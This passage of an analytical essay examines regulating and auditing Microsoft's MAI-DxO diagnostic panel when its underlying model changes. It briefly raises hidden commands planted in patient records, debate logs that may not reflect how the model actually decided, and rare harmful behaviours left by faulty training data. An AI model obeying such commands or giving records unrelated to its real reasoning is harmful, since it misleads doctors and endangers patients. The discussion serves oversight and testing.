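Suppose the FDA had authorised MAI-DxO with GPT-5 and Microsoft then moved it to GPT-5.5. In Microsoft's tests on the journal's cases, the panel was more accurate with the newer model but lost most of its savings. The hospital would be getting a noticeably different product, even if Microsoft hadn't changed any prompts.

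Changes to an approved device generally need a further application to the FDA. A maker can avoid some of these applications if the FDA authorises a predetermined change control plan with the device, describing future changes and how the maker will test them. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* explains that the device must remain safe and effective, and that a plan includes performance requirements and rules for labelling or notification. The law firm Ballard Spahr (2025) advises companies to carry out the changes exactly as planned.

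This is awkward for a system that depends on another company's releases. When GPT-5 was new, Microsoft couldn't have described GPT-5.5 in a plan, because it didn't exist yet. Microsoft could have described the tests that any replacement would have to pass, but the FDA hasn't settled whether a plan that allows any model passing those tests is specific enough. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) describes options under consideration that range from records in the maker's own quality system to FDA authorisation before each change.

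A sensible retest would go well beyond the headline score:

- Accuracy and cost under every budget setting that hospitals use, on cases too recent for the new model to have trained on.
- The certainty threshold, since a new model may call itself 90% sure more readily than the old one did.
- Healthy patients, whom SDBench doesn't include, to see whether the new model suspects disease too often.
- Hidden commands in letters and records, since a new model may be easier or harder to fool.
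- Doctors working with the system, because a model that writes more persuasively may make them less likely to catch its mistakes.

The number of cases matters too. For a score of about 80% on 304 cases, the margin of error is roughly 4.5 points either way. The number of cases needed for a chosen margin is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

where p is the expected accuracy. With p at 80% and a margin of two points, n is about 1,500. Running both models on the same cases would reduce the number needed to compare them, but rare errors are harder to find. If the new model made a dangerous mistake in one patient out of 200, it would have about a 22% chance of getting through 304 cases without making it once.

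If the change fell within a plan the FDA had authorised, Microsoft would have to record the test results and inform users as the plan required. Otherwise it would have to apply to the FDA before releasing the new version. In Europe, it would have to submit a substantial change to its notified body before release, though the AI Act will allow an exception for changes that the maker specified in advance and the original assessment covered. The hospital would need enough notice to update its instructions and warn its doctors, preferably with a comparison of the old and new versions' errors.

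OpenAI would not have to notify the hospital. California's law requires frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new frontier model, but not to trace every medical product that uses it. A supplier might also alter a model without changing its name, and the FDA has asked how device makers should detect such changes. Microsoft could run the same few hundred cases every night and investigate if the answers shifted, or insist on a fixed version. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper*, by Innolitics, a consulting firm for device makers, lists similar ideas from the FDA's paper, including repeated benchmarking and having independent clinicians review samples of real use.

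All this checking conflicts with the pace that Microsoft hopes for. Suleyman told TechCrunch, according to Сизов, that progress becomes very fast once a company deploys a model, finds its gaps and fixes them. That has worked for chatbots and coding tools, but in a regulated device each fix is a change that might introduce a new fault. A company can move that fast only if its change plan is broad and its tests are largely automatic.

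### Does orchestration make the system easier to audit?

King and Nori argue that the model-agnostic approach "promotes auditability and resilience". They also expect the orchestrator to provide the consistency and transparency that users need in order to trust it.

The claim that MAI-DxO can be audited is partly right, because its panel's debate leaves a record of the leading diagnoses, the objections, and the tests it ordered or cancelled. A hospital could search thousands of these records for cases in which the panel cancelled a scan and the patient later came back sicker. This would be much harder with a model used alone that gave only its final answer. Microsoft could also change one rule, rerun the same cases and compare the results.

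But the model wrote the record, and it may have reached its conclusion in some other way. GPT-5 and o3 are reasoning models, and OpenAI has generally given its customers only a summary of the reasoning behind each reply. Dr. Challenger's objection might sound convincing but have had no effect on the diagnosis. Microsoft could test this by deleting the objection from the transcript and letting the model continue. If the diagnosis almost never changed, the debate would be a poor guide to the model's reasons.

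A reviewer also can't tell from the log which medical texts OpenAI trained the model on, or whether training left a harmful behavior that appears only in rare circumstances. If faulty training data made the model handle one drug's side effects badly, the log would show nothing unusual until a patient taking that drug arrived, and even then the reasoning might look sound. Microsoft could add a new rule to the prompts, but only OpenAI could correct the weights.

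If OpenAI's service failed, Microsoft could technically send the same prompts to Gemini within minutes, but a hospital shouldn't accept that switch unless Microsoft had already tested MAI-DxO with Gemini and obtained any permission it needed. Keeping two approved versions would roughly double the testing, and the second model might still share some of the first one's mistakes, because their developers train on much of the same public text. For many hospitals, going back to ordinary care until the service returned would be safer.

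The argument is therefore much stronger for the product than for the underlying model. Microsoft can record what MAI-DxO does, restrict it and replace the model inside it. These controls are useful, but Microsoft can apply them only after the model has been trained.

### Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI

Microsoft has an unusually strong position with OpenAI, its main supplier. Under an amended agreement announced on 27 April, Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's intellectual property "for models and products through 2032" (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI's products will normally appear first on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Microsoft remains a major shareholder in OpenAI, with a 27% stake according to The Next Web's *Microsoft drops its exclusive licence to OpenAI’s technology*.

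Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell through any cloud company. A competitor could therefore build its own panel of simulated doctors on GPT-5.5 and offer it to the same hospitals. Microsoft's advantage in medicine would have to come from its orchestration, its access to hospitals or a better model of its own.

OpenAI will also keep paying Microsoft a share of its revenue through 2030, up to a total cap. This gives Microsoft a modest reason to favour OpenAI's models in MAI-DxO even if another model, such as Claude, made fewer mistakes. A hospital would benefit from asking for the test results of several models before accepting Microsoft's choice.

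The published terms of Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI don't mention medical products or give Microsoft a say in how OpenAI trains its models. They also don't specify whether Microsoft may keep a model running for hospitals after OpenAI retires it. Microsoft's licence to OpenAI's models makes that more plausible than it would be for an ordinary customer, but a hospital would need the commitment in its own contract. The agreement gives Microsoft no such rights over Gemini or Claude.

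If a supplier retired the model, Microsoft would have to replace it as described above, on the supplier's timetable. That might be routine with a year's notice and a change plan already in place, but with three months' notice Microsoft might have to either rush the tests or withdraw MAI-DxO from hospitals. A downloadable model such as MedGemma avoids this deadline, but the hospital has to accept that the model will fall behind and that someone other than the original developer may have to deal with any security problems.

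### What will the Beth Israel Deaconess study test?

The FDA discussion paper suggests judging generative AI somewhat as medical schools judge doctors, first with benchmark tests and then with confirmation in the clinic. Microsoft has done the benchmark testing with SDBench, and its planned study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston could begin the clinical confirmation.

The study is prospective, so researchers will follow new patients rather than use old records. MAI-DxO will talk to consenting patients alongside their usual care, and the doctors will assess them independently. EconoTimes reported in October 2026 that Microsoft had given no start date. According to Сизов, Dominic King told TechCrunch that the technology was ready for evaluation in real conditions and that he expected this to be the largest study of its kind.

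Google has already done something similar at the same hospital. In October 2026 it published a study in *The Lancet* of AMIE, its diagnostic chatbot, which talked to real patients while doctors supervised live.

The Boston study will test MAI-DxO in ways that SDBench couldn't. Real patients forget details, contradict themselves and describe symptoms in their own words, whereas the Gatekeeper replied in clear clinical language. Some patients will have nothing serious, so the researchers can count how often MAI-DxO suggests a disease that the patient doesn't have. However, people who are unconscious, confused or in severe pain may be unable to take part, and they include some of the patients who most need a fast diagnosis.

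The parallel design protects patients from MAI-DxO's mistakes but limits what researchers can learn. If MAI-DxO requests a biopsy that the doctors don't order, there will be no result, and this time there is no Gatekeeper to generate one. The researchers can judge whether the request was reasonable, but they can't know what would have followed. For the same reason, they can only estimate how much money the system would have saved.

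When MAI-DxO and a doctor name different diseases, the doctor isn't automatically right, so the researchers would also need later test results or a follow-up some weeks afterwards to determine which diagnosis was correct. They haven't explained in the published descriptions how they will decide.

Because MAI-DxO won't direct treatment, the study can't show whether patients recover better with it. It also won't show whether doctors who see its advice make better decisions or start to trust it too much. Answering those questions would require a trial in which some doctors receive the advice and others don't. Running a second underlying model on the same patients' conversations would help show how much the results depend on the model, but Microsoft has announced no plan to do this.
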